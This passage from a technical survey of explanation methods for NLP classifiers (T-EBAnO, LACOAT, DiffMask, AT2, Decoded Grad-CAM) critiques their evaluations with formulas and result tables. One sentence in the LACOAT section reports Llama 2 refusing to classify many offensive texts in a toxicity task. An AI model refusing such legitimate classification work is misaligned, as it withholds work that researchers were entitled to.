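The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are a compromise between finding influential clusters and keeping them small. When Ventura and colleagues explained BERT's predictions for 512 AG News articles, raising the weight on influence from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the clusters' share of the words from 11% to 31% and their average nPIR from 0.31 to 0.64. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which divided the nPIR by the number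 of words. That rule penalised size so heavily that one word with an nPIR of 0.1 scored higher than a cluster of 15 words with an nPIR of 0.99.

### How often the clusters matter

T-EBAnO can also group words without hidden states, either by part of speech (adjectives, nouns, verbs, adverbs and all other words) or by sentence. Ventura and colleagues compared these groupings with the clusters on 400 IMDB film reviews, using a fine-tuned BERT-base model with 86% accuracy. The table shows the share of reviews in which each kind of grouping produced at least one highly influential group.

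| How the words were grouped | Single groups | Single groups and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of hidden states | 75% | 86% |
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% |
| Sentences | 22% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 80% | 90% |

Clustering had many more chances to succeed, with 119 clusters for a review of 224 words compared with five part-of-speech groups. Allowing pairs of parts of speech adds at most ten groups, and this alone raises their success rate from 33% to 70%. Some clusters are also large, since dividing a review in two puts at least half of its words in one cluster. Much of the 42-point gap may therefore come from the number and size of the groups rather than the hidden states.

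A comparison with random groups deals with both problems. For each text, Ventura and colleagues drew five random groups of one word, five of two words, and so on up to 80% of the text, which gave at least five times as many groups as the clustering. They picked the best random group with the same FIS formula, then compared the sizes of the winning groups that had an nPIR of at least 0.9. On IMDB, three quarters of the winning clusters contained less than 35% of the words, compared with less than 55% for the random groups. On AG News, the limits were 50% and 70%. The clustering took 35 seconds per review, and the random method took 215.

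This is the paper's best evidence that the hidden states contribute something, because both kinds of groups went through the same selection and the random ones had more attempts. It shows that clustering finds more compact groups than random grouping does, but random grouping is a weak baseline. A stronger comparison would cluster the words by public word vectors trained independently of the model, or combine the words that occlusion ranks highest.

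Deletion also works much better for some classes than for others. Ventura and colleagues explained 2,250 predictions of a toxic-comment classifier built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. When clusters could also be paired, they produced a highly influential group for 98% of the comments that the classifier called toxic, but for only 12% of those it called clean. The other groupings did no better on clean comments. A comment counts as clean because it contains nothing offensive, so removing a small group of words would not make it toxic. Explanations of grammar judgments were similarly uneven, often consisting of a few faulty words for ungrammatical sentences but tending to include most of the sentence for grammatical ones.

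### What the groups look like to people

In the two-sentence example about the awful film, the best cluster was "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", with an nPIR of 0.984. The two adjectives alone, grouped by part of speech without using hidden states, were more influential, with an nPIR of 0.998.

On longer texts the clusters can be hard to interpret. For one negative review, deleting all the adjectives gave an nPIR of 0.003, deleting all the verbs gave 0.137, and deleting both gave 0.915. Deleting a single cluster from the division into 15 gave 0.899 and removed far fewer words. Ventura and colleagues describe this cluster as "an apparently random pool of words", though they consider its small size an advantage for the reader.

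In another example, BERT misclassified a favourable review as negative with a probability of 0.99. The best cluster was two occurrences of the word "there". Deleting them flipped the prediction, with an nPIR of 0.651, which corresponds to the negative-class probability falling to about 0.37. Ventura and colleagues conclude that a user should doubt a prediction that depends on such a word. That is sound advice for this text, but the deletion also made "How many movies are there that you can think of" ungrammatical. The flip may be due as much to BERT's response to broken sentences as to the role of "there" in the original.

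In a survey, 108 computer science researchers and students each rated two groups of words from each of 20 texts, one with a high nPIR and one neutral. They generally found the high-nPIR group more relevant, and 79% gave the explanations one of the top two marks for being easy to understand. Ventura and colleagues show the agreement with nPIR in a bar chart but don't report a correlation coefficient. The survey used only correctly classified texts, for which a sensible reader and a working model should rely on much the same words. It therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness.

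T-EBAnO can also add up its explanations over a collection of texts, which makes some biases visible. For the toxic-comment classifier, the word with the highest total was "stupid" (0.31), followed by the surname of a well-known politician (0.28). With that name as the subject, "is an awesome man" got a toxicity score of 0.17, while "is an intellectual" got 0.89. For positive reviews, "film" (0.60) and "movie" (0.48) have higher totals than "good" (0.21) and "great" (0.20). Ventura and colleagues infer that BERT uses such neutral words in combination with words of opinion. But every word in a winning cluster receives the cluster's full nPIR, so common words would also get high totals if they had merely ended up in the same clusters as the words that mattered.

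### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Ventura and colleagues then compared T-EBAnO with LIME and SHAP in a deletion test on two newly trained BERT models. T-EBAnO's explanations covered an average of about 20% of the words in IMDB reviews and 30% in AG News articles, so the researchers removed the 20% or 30% of words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. They ran everything on one processor without a graphics card.

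| Method | IMDB: average fall in probability | IMDB: time per text | AG News: average fall in probability | AG News: time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-EBAnO | 71% | 38 s | 75% | 4 s |
| LIME | 48% | 304 s | 60% | 239 s |
| SHAP | 59% | 484 s | 61% | 16 s |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that T-EBAnO is more faithful than LIME and SHAP, but the test favours it. T-EBAnO deletes each cluster of words, measures how far the probability falls, and returns a cluster chosen largely for that fall. The test then deletes the same words from the same text and measures the same fall again. LIME and SHAP estimate a score for each word, but they don't measure the effect of removing their top 20% together before the test.

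Matching the methods by average length gives T-EBAnO a second advantage. It can remove 5% of the words in one review and 40% in another, when removing more words causes a larger fall, while LIME and SHAP have to remove a fixed share. The test would be fairer if it took several groups of different sizes from every method and selected among them in the same way. It would also help to replace the words in the selected groups instead of deleting them, since Basu and Chakraborty showed that this change can reverse a ranking.

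This doesn't make T-EBAnO's scores wrong. Searching directly makes sense if the goal is to find a small set of words whose deletion changes a prediction, and T-EBAnO found such sets more often than the top words from LIME or SHAP formed one. But the result can't show that using hidden states made the explanations more faithful, because a search without hidden states would have had the same advantages.

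T-EBAnO's speed advantage also comes mainly from running the model fewer times. Ventura and colleagues set LIME to use 5,000 altered versions of each text, many times more than the 119 clusters of a 224-word review. LIME is faster with fewer versions, but its explanations become somewhat less stable. They report that T-EBAnO is 10 to 100 times faster, although on AG News it was only four times as fast as SHAP.

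### How many layers T-EBAnO uses

T-EBAnO uses four of BERT's twelve layers, and does the same for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. For the LSTM classifier, it uses only the embedding layer, which was initialized with GloVe, a public table of word vectors. This layer comes before any processing of context, so a word has the same vector in every text. For ULMFiT, another LSTM-based model, it takes a single vector of 400 numbers per word from the encoder. The name "multi-layer word embedding" therefore fits only two of the four models, and no version uses all the layers.

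Ventura and colleagues explain their choice of BERT layers by citing research which found that later layers hold more context-specific information. They expect the last layer alone to be too specific and the first layers too general, but they report no experiment with other layers. They vary only the two weights in the FIS formula.

One could defend the choice by pointing to the residual stream. If u₉ is what layer 9 adds to the stream, u₁₀ what layer 10 adds, and so on, then without normalisation

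h₉ + h₁₀ + h₁₁ + h₁₂ = 4h₈ + 4u₉ + 3u₁₀ + 2u₁₁ + u₁₂

h₈ still contains whatever the first eight layers left in the stream. But the last hidden state, h₈ + u₉ + u₁₀ + u₁₁ + u₁₂, contains all the same terms as the sum of the last four layers. Summing the layers changes only the proportions, giving layer 9's update four times the weight of layer 12's. BERT's normalisation makes the real proportions more complicated. The paper leaves open whether summing four layers produces better clusters than using the last layer alone or all twelve.

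The argument for using all layers also has a gap. Every layer contributes to the prediction, but the probability after a deletion already reflects all twelve layers, because the shortened text passes through them. The same is true of occlusion, which nobody would describe as mining the knowledge in the layers.

The LSTM results give a rough idea of how well clustering works with only context-free vectors. With pairs allowed, clustering produced a highly influential group for 55% of all comments, and grouping by part of speech did so for 53%. On BERT the figures were 86% and 70%. This is consistent with contextual hidden states making better clusters, but it is only a hint, because the task, the texts and the type of model also changed.

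### Layers that propose and layers that serve as evidence

T-EBAnO uses hidden states only to choose which words to delete together. It then measures how much each group matters using only two output probabilities, p and q, so its scoring is output-only. A group taken from a thesaurus would get exactly the same nPIR as an identical group found by clustering.

Information that the model ignores can distort the clusters, which can hide an influential group or pad it with useless words, as "was" and "movie" padded the group around "awful". But this distortion can't give an irrelevant group a high nPIR, because the score depends on how the model responds to the deletion. For the same reason, hidden states can't correct the score when a deletion is misleading, such as the one that removed "there".

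T-EBAnO uses hidden representations only to propose groups of words, then tests each group by deleting it. This approach could also help explain commercial models that show users only their outputs. One could cluster the words using an open model, delete each cluster from the closed model's input, and measure how the closed model's output changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that word-level attributions transfer poorly between models, but this procedure would take only the candidate groups from the open model. Ventura and colleagues did not try it.

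Other methods use hidden states as evidence, so the content of the explanation depends on them even after the method has chosen the words to explain. Two models with identical outputs can then receive different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues would consider this a defect, but it may be the whole purpose for people who want to know how a model reached its answer.

### LACOAT explains a word by its neighbours

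Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, also cluster hidden states, but they use the clusters as explanations. They argue that highlighting a word does not show which of its meanings or roles the model relied on. The word "trump", for example, can be a verb, a family name or part of a building's name. Their method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), groups words in the training data that have similar hidden states, and calls each group a latent concept. It then explains a prediction by using an important word's hidden state to identify the latent concept the word belongs to.

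The first step takes place once for each model and layer. LACOAT runs the training texts through the model and saves the hidden state of each word at the chosen layer. To keep the clustering manageable, it leaves out words that occur fewer than five times and takes at most 20 random occurrences of each of the others. It keeps the vector at the classification token for every text. The clustering begins with every vector in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters A and B with the smallest value of

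|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖²

This is how much a merger increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres. Merging stops at 400 clusters for sentiment and 600 for parts of speech, for example.

To explain a new prediction, LACOAT computes integrated gradients at the chosen layer and keeps the highest-scoring positions that together account for half of the attribution. A logistic regression trained on the cluster labels from the first step then assigns the hidden state at each of these positions to a latent concept. ChatGPT receives the input and the concept and describes what they have in common.

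In LACOAT, the output determines where to look, through the gradients, and the hidden state determines what to report. T-EBAnO swaps these roles. It also clusters only the words of one text, while LACOAT clusters words from thousands of texts.

Connecting a prediction to training data can reveal what word scores leave out. In one case, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more training) labelled a harmless comment with religious terms as toxic. The matching concept contained many insults. According to ChatGPT's description, the comment and the concept both involved religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. They also compared RoBERTa with its multilingual relative, XLM-R. The two models were fine-tuned on the same data and made the same correct prediction for the same input, but XLM-R's concept was a large, varied group of words,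 many of them about finance, while RoBERTa's was a small group of mostly units of measurement.

### The choice of layer in LACOAT

Each LACOAT explanation uses a single layer, although the method can produce one for every layer. When RoBERTa classified a negative review, the concept at layer 0 (the embeddings) contained both favourable and unfavourable comparative and superlative adjectives. By layer 6 it consisted of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12 the most important position was the classification token, so the concept was a set of whole training texts, of which LACOAT shows five at random. Yu and colleagues consider the last layer the most informative and concentrate on it.

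Their tables show the drawbacks of this choice. They counted the clusters in which at least 90% of the members came from texts with the same sentiment label. They also held out a tenth of the clustered vectors and measured how often the logistic regression assigned them to the correct cluster.

| Layer | BERT: clusters dominated by one label, out of 400 | BERT: correct assignments | RoBERTa: clusters dominated by one label, out of 400 | RoBERTa: correct assignments |
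|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 45 | 99.95% |
| 6 | 57 | 96.4% | 46 | 97.4% |
| 9 | 70 | 90.4% | 352 | 75.4% |
| 10 | 156 | 83.1% | 375 | 65.8% |
| 12 | 311 | 68.2% | 380 | 70.8% |

LACOAT reliably finds the right concept in the early layers, but that concept has little to do with the prediction. In the last layer, the concepts correspond to the predictions, but LACOAT assigns the wrong one roughly three times in ten. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to the last layer's clusters lying close together, and point out that the correct cluster is among the top five in about 95% of cases. The errors matter less if the neighbouring clusters are similar, but LACOAT shows its user only one concept.

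Even concepts that matched the label perfectly could explain little. Fine-tuning pushes the last hidden states of positive and negative reviews apart, because the output head has to separate them. Explaining a negative prediction with a cluster of other negative reviews mostly repeats the prediction, unless those reviews share more than their label, such as complaints about the same aspect of a film.

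The clusters can fail altogether on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. No single label dominated any of the 400 clusters in BERT's last layer, even though the model was 84% accurate. For RoBERTa, one label dominated in 82% of the clusters.

Yu and colleagues prompted the newest model in their experiments, Llama 2 7B (2023), without fine-tuning it, and clustered only the vectors at the last token of the prompt. For sentiment, one label dominated 67% of the clusters in the last layer, and the regression assigned 66% of held-out vectors correctly. The most important vector lay in a cluster that matched the prediction in 71% of cases, compared with more than 99% for the three fine-tuned models. For toxicity, this figure was 44%, partly because the model refused to classify many offensive texts.

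The clustering also does not scale easily to a million tokens, and the concepts lack coherence with fewer than about 1,000 training examples.

### People's ratings of LACOAT

Four people judged explanations of 50 predictions, 28 of them correct. By majority, they saw a relation between the input and the concept in 48 cases and found the concept helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions of the concepts helped in only 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. They helped with only one of the 22 incorrect predictions. In one example, a BERT-era part-of-speech tagger mistook the adjective "deputy" for a noun. The concept contained both nouns and adjectives, a useful clue to the error, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns.

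Yu and colleagues withhold the prediction from ChatGPT. When they included it, ChatGPT produced an explanation linking the input, the concept and the label, whether or not the label was correct. Adding a fluent description at the end can therefore make an explanation less faithful.

In a second study, four people ranked the usefulness of LACOAT, integrated gradients and Cockatiel, another concept-based method, on 100 examples. When their rankings were averaged, LACOAT came first or tied for first in 89% of cases. The participants saw LACOAT's concepts from layers 0, 6 and 12, but integrated gradients only from layer 0 and Cockatiel only from layer 12. Yu and colleagues say this shows each method at its best, since integrated gradients at layer 12 would highlight only the classification token. But the difference in layers means the study can't separate the value of concepts from the value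 of seeing three layers instead of one.

### Subtracting a concept

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues intervene on the hidden state instead of deleting words. They average the training vectors in the most important concept, subtract this average from the last hidden state at the classification token, and see whether the prediction changes. As a control, they subtract random vectors of the same length. These are the results for RoBERTa:

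| Task | Predictions changed by subtracting the concept | Predictions changed by subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.83% | 0.55% |

LACOAT's intervention provides evidence that the model's answer responds to the representation in the explanation, which probes do not provide. But the random control is weak because, in a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, including the one that separates positive from negative reviews. Subtracting it hardly moves the hidden state along that direction.

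A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the output head computes the lead of "negative" over "positive" as a weighted sum w · h of the hidden state h. Subtracting the concept's average c leaves

w · (h − c) = w · h − w · c

The second term is the average lead among the members of the concept. If h is a typical member, its lead is below that average about half the time, and then the prediction flips. This estimate simplifies RoBERTa's output head to a weighted sum, but it is close to the 44% and 46% in the table. Subtracting the average of any other group of reviews that the model classifies as negative with similar confidence would have much the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that the concept's vector carries the predicted label, but not that the specific concept mattered. Subtracting the average of a different concept with the same label would test whether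 it did, but Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

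## DiffMask: using hidden states to decide which words can be removed

DiffMask (Differentiable Masking) learns from many texts to use hidden states to recognise words that are not needed for a prediction. T-EBAnO instead begins a new search for every text, looking for words whose deletion changes the prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) developed DiffMask for BERT models in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They objected that searching each text separately is slow and removes too many words.

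### Subsets that are too small

Suppose a model reads the digits 8 3 1 8 8 5 and has to decide whether there are more 8s than 1s. To answer correctly for every input, it has to count every 8 and every 1. But a search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer "yes" returns a single 8, because one 8 is still more than no 1s. When the right answer is "no", the search can remove every digit. The sufficiency measure of DeYoung and colleagues would give the single 8 a perfect score, even though it leaves out most of the digits the model counted.

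De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Once the answer is known, a search can find that a digit was unnecessary, but this "does not mean that the model 'knows' it can be dropped". *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) mentions a common case from question answering, where a search keeps the answer and deletes the rest of the text. Their method, GraphMask, applies the idea behind DiffMask to graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph.

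### How DiffMask chooses words

DiffMask runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the full text and DiffMask saves the hidden states. A small classifier for each layer then decides, for every token, whether to keep or replace it. The mask for layer 6 combines the decisions of all the classifiers up to layer 6, so a token that one of them discards stays out of the later masks. In the second run, the model receives

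x̂ᵢ = zᵢ xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) b

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, zᵢ is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "replace", and b is a learned baseline vector that is the same for every token and text. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the classifiers and b.

The aim is to keep as few tokens as possible while the difference D between the original output y and the new output ŷ stays within a limit m. Training turns the limit into a price λ:

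maximise over λ, minimise over the classifiers and b: Σ [ expected number of tokens kept + λ (D(y, ŷ) − m) ]

The sum is over the training texts. If the output changes too much, λ rises, which discourages the classifiers from removing tokens, and λ falls again when the change is within the limit, so they can remove more.

GraphMask sets the limit at 0.03. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, a mask that lowered the film review's probability from 0.78 to 0.75 would be well within the limit, with D at 0.002, while one that lowered it to 0.66 would slightly exceed it, with D at 0.035. But a single λ covers the whole training set, so the limit holds only on average. Users should therefore check the second run's prediction for their own text before calling the missing words irrelevant.

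A yes-or-no mask is hard to train by gradient descent, because a small change in a classifier's weights usually leaves the mask exactly as it was. DiffMask therefore uses random gates drawn from what is known as the Hard Concrete distribution. The classifier produces a number γ for each token, and training draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, s(r − l) + l))

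The constant τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1, l is slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1. With l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, an s of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which the second formula cuts off at exactly 0. An s of 0.95 becomes exactly 1, and an s of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The gate is thus often fully shut or fully open, yet training can still follow a gradient through the values in between. The probability that it is not shut also changes smoothly with γ:

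P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(γ − τ log(−l/r))

With GraphMask's τ of 1/3, the probability that a token's gate is open is 0.94 for γ = 2 and 0.04 for γ = −4. A half-open gate counts as open because it lets some information through. The sum of these probabilities over all tokens is the expected number of tokens kept, and each probability also serves as its token's attribution.

### One masker for many inputs

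Amortisation means training one set of classifiers on many examples and then using it on new ones. De Cao and colleagues tested it on the digit-counting task, where a correct explanation must mark every occurrence of the two digits in the question. Exact search kept a single 8, while DiffMask's attributions came close to the correct ones.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues give detailed figures for a very similar task, in which a network sees coloured edges instead of digits and decides whether one colour outnumbers another. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong in a correct explanation, recall is the share of correct edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

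| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest subset | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained on many examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The search kept no irrelevant edges but missed five out of six relevant ones. Optimising GraphMask separately for each example led to much the same mistake. Integrated gradients, which does not look for a small subset, did far better. However, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had to tune a cut-off to turn its scores into yes-or-no decisions.

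Amortisation works so well here partly because of how the network is built. The classifier receives identical numbers for all edges of one colour in an example, so it has to keep all of them or none. In BERT, by contrast, two occurrences of the same word have different hidden states because their positions and contexts differ, so a classifier could learn to keep the first "awful" in a review and drop the second. Training on many texts makes such shortcuts harder to find than searching separately for each text does, but it does not rule them out.

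Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested GraphMask on a real task, explaining a three-layer graph network that answers questions from several documents. Amortised GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges lowered it to 55.2%. About half of the kept edges (51.6%) were in the bottom layer. In the version without amortisation, 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top layer. Dropping the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, which supports the amortised explanation.

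The explanation still depends somewhat on the masker's random starting weights. Across five training runs on this task, the masks agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment and for SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. In the sentiment model, DiffMask tended to keep adjectives and nouns and remove determiners, pronouns and punctuation. This pattern is plausible, but a dictionary of opinion words would produce a similar one.

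In one question-answering example, the 24-layer model took 13 to 16 layers to discard "Santa Clara Marriott", a hotel named in the passage that was not the answer. This means that from about those layers on, a simple classifier can be used to identify the name as dispensable from the hidden states. It does not show that the model treated the hotel as a possible answer until then. As with any probe, the information may have been there earlier in a form that the classifier could not detect.

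In the second run, DiffMask replaces the words at the input, so the model processes the passage without the hotel's name from the start. An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the name, but not that layers 17 to 24 ignored it in the original run. DiffMask can also replace hidden states instead of input words, which tests more directly what the later layers use.

### What the hidden states add

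At layer 0, BERT's vector for a token contains only the token, its position and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. A classifier can learn from this that "the" is usually dispensable, but it can't tell the right hotel from the wrong one. Later hidden states contain the context it needs, so DiffMask can remove more words when it reads them. Comparing layers therefore shows roughly when the model has enough information to do without those words.

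A separate neural network could instead get context from the text itself and learn to predict the same masks. De Cao and colleagues correctly object that such an explainer can't show how decisions form across the layers. But this objection concerns what the explanation covers, and doesn't show that hidden states lead to a better choice of words.

The 58-point gap between the two versions of GraphMask does not settle this either, because the versions differ in both their inputs and how they learn. The version without amortisation adjusts each gate directly and uses no hidden states. On the counting task, the amortised classifier needs only the edge's colour and the question, which are both in the input. A fairer test would train two maskers on the same texts with the same objective, one that takes BERT's hidden states as input and one that uses a separate text encoder, and compare their masks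 with a known correct explanation.

### Could the masker learn the task itself?

A trained masker might predict the answer itself and choose words that lead to it, whether or not the original model relied on them. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show an extreme case using L2X, a method that trains a selector together with a new predictor. The selector chose one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel reveals almost nothing about a digit's shape, but its position can encode the digit, with one location for 0, another for 1 and so on. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a pair of networks uses at most one feature.

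DiffMask avoids this form of the problem by keeping the analysed model, BERT, fixed. BERT therefore can't learn a code from the masker, and its existing weights have to produce the output from the remaining words.

A subtler shortcut is still possible. Near the last layer, the model's hidden states for a film review may already reveal that the prediction is "positive". A classifier that reads them could learn to keep "gorgeous" and drop "witty" and "seductive" whenever one strong adjective is enough to preserve the output. The explanation would then leave out too many words, which is the problem amortisation was meant to prevent. Amortisation protects best against this in the early layers, where the hidden states don't yet reveal the prediction.

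With a fixed model, an explanation can also leave out words that determine how the model uses the rest of the input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When a patient's troponin level is abnormal, heart scans matter for predicting death, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Suppose a fixed model works this way and treats the baseline like a normal level. A masker with access to the patient's troponin level could then remove it whenever it is normal without changing the output. The explanation would omit troponin for those patients, even though the model used it for everyone.

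De Cao and colleagues do not answer the objection directly. They keep the classifiers simple, which limits how much of the task the classifiers can solve on their own. But this helps little when the hidden states already contain the answer, since even a linear probe can then extract it.

Keeping the model fixed also brings back the problem of unnatural text. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) found that masking words step by step made classifiers similar to BERT behave unpredictably. They also note that this masking resembles adversarial attacks, which search for changes that fool a model. DiffMask's learned baseline should disturb the model less than an arbitrary mask token, because it is trained to preserve the output. But this training may also lead the masker and the baseline to settle on combinations that preserve the output by accident.

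Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a check that trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of their features hidden, then tests whether the evaluator can predict the label from the features an explanation selects. For DiffMask, the evaluator would have to learn BERT's outputs instead of the true labels. This would expose a mask that works as a code, because the evaluator never learned the code. A mask that keeps only "gorgeous" would still pass, since that word is enough to suggest a positive review.

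### Amortised explanations of newer models

There appears to be no published application of DiffMask itself to a large generative model since 2025. The closest successor is AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It also learns from many examples how to explain new ones, but it reads attention weights, not hidden states, and gives each part of the input a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. The score of a word or sentence is

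Σ θ(layer, head) × attention that this head pays to it while the model writes its answer

where θ is one learned coefficient per attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs only 1,024 of them. In an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three field-goal distances that the model mentioned in its answer about a football match, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated text. AT2 learns to trust heads like the one in layer 19.

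AT2 also does not look for a minimal subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of the input and train the coefficients to predict how each removal changes the probability of the answer. In the digit example, every 8 affects that probability in some of the reduced inputs, so every 8 can receive credit. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those of methods that perform many removals for each new text, and several times faster to compute. AT2 also has little capacity to learn the task itself, because it has so few coefficients and no access to the content of the hidden states.

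*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also uses amortisation, but without any access to the model. It trains a separate network on many prompts and responses to score how well their sentences fit together, partly because explainers given only small variations of one input can create illusions. *DiffuMask* (2026) has a similar name to DiffMask, but it shortens prompts rather than explaining predictions.

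Research on newer models still uses learned masks over hidden states, but for a different purpose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study how language models work internally, includes a masking method that selects individual dimensions of a hidden state to find where the model stores a particular intermediate result. This method was a strong baseline, but a method that can also select directions combining several dimensions did better.

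## Decoded Grad-CAM: scoring words from one chosen layer

Decoded Grad-CAM requires no training, unlike DiffMask, which needs many texts to train its classifiers. It takes the hidden states after a single layer of a classifier such as RoBERTa, estimates how much each contributed to the predicted class, and assigns those contributions to the input words. Hou and Castanon (2023) offer it in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* as an alternative to methods that compute scores at the embeddings, before the first layer.

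They argue that scores from the embeddings mix the reasons for a decision with general language processing. Citing a survey of 150 papers on BERT, they say that lower layers hold the most information about word order, middle layers hold syntax, and final layers are the most specific to the task. A score that uses only later layers, such as those above layer 7, should leave out signals unrelated to the class.

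Layers 1 to 7 produce the hidden states after layer 7, so the score includes any word-order information still in the residual stream. Word order can decide the class, as in "not long, just good" and "not good, just long". The method leaves out only how the words produced those hidden states.

### Scoring positions

Grad-CAM comes from image classification. Hou and Castanon's version for text multiplies each number in a hidden state by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that number, and adds up the products:

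aᵢ = Σₖ (∂y/∂hᵢₖ) × hᵢₖ

Here y is the logit of the predicted class and hᵢₖ is the k-th number in the hidden state at position i. The total aᵢ estimates how far the logit would fall if that hidden state were all zeros, assuming the layers above respond linearly. Plain Grad-CAM then replaces negative totals with zero (ReLU).

Suppose that a model classifies "gorgeous movie" as positive and that its hidden states have only two numbers each.

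| Position | Hidden state | Gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| "movie" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The position of "movie" has the higher total. At the embeddings, this would mean the word "movie" had the higher score. After several layers, it might not mean that, because attention may have moved information from "gorgeous" to the position of "movie".

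*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measures this mixing in BERT by how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input word. A word's median share of the influence on its own position is 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Some other word has more influence than the original one at 18% of positions in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. Even so, a trained linear map could match 93% of the last layer's hidden states to the right word in the sentence. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports that masked language models mix in little context at each step. Treating each position as its original word is therefore a rough but not meaningless approximation.

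### Mapping positions back to words

Hou and Castanon do the mapping with the head that predicted masked words during pretraining. They apply it to the chosen layer as if that were the last one, which is also the idea behind the logit lens. For each position, the head returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon keep the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the input and use them as weights:

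score of token w = ReLU( Σᵢ Pᵢ(w) × aᵢ )

In the example, suppose that the head gives "gorgeous" 0.8 and "movie" 0.1 at the first position, and "gorgeous" 0.5 and "movie" 0.3 at the second. The scores are then

"gorgeous": 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3

"movie": 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.0

Now "gorgeous" ranks first. The two scores add up to 3.3 instead of the original 4 because the head assigned the remaining probability to tokens outside the text, such as "film". An optional threshold limits each position's contribution to its most probable input tokens. All occurrences of a token share one score, so the method can't distinguish the two uses of "good" in "good actors, but not a good film".

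The head was trained only on the last layer's output. Hou and Castanon conjecture that it can also decode earlier layers, as a "universal decoder", because each layer's output is roughly a weighted combination of its inputs and so stays in the same space. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, give reason to doubt this. They applied the head of a 24-layer BERT directly to earlier layers and checked whether its top word was among the model's final top predictions. In the first ten layers, it almost never was. Fitting a linear map to each layer raised the success rate there to between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and on how many of the final predictions counted as top predictions.

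That experiment covered only masked positions, where BERT has to infer the word. Decoded Grad-CAM is mostly used to decode words that the model can see, which should be easier. But in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained their own masked-word models and found that the hidden states lost some information about visible words through successive layers, regaining it only in the top two. The head may therefore be least reliable in the middle layers, where Decoded Grad-CAM gets its best results.

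Another problem is that the head estimates which word belongs at a position, while the method uses it to estimate how much each input word influenced that position. A perfect head would predict "movie" at the position of "movie", however much information had arrived from "gorgeous", so the mapping would change nothing. Hou and Castanon do not report layer 7 scores without the mapping, so their results don't show whether it helps.

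### Results by layer

The experiments use the 12-layer RoBERTa-base model on two datasets. SST-2 has 872 validation sentences from film reviews, and AG News has 7,600 test articles on four topics. The hiding test is a deletion test that masks tokens in order of importance, and the revealing test is the matching insertion test. Each figure below is the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where higher is better for revealing and lower for hiding. Hou and Castanon give figures only for the layers that did best on each dataset.

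| Method | SST-2: revealing | SST-2: hiding | AG News: revealing | AG News: hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
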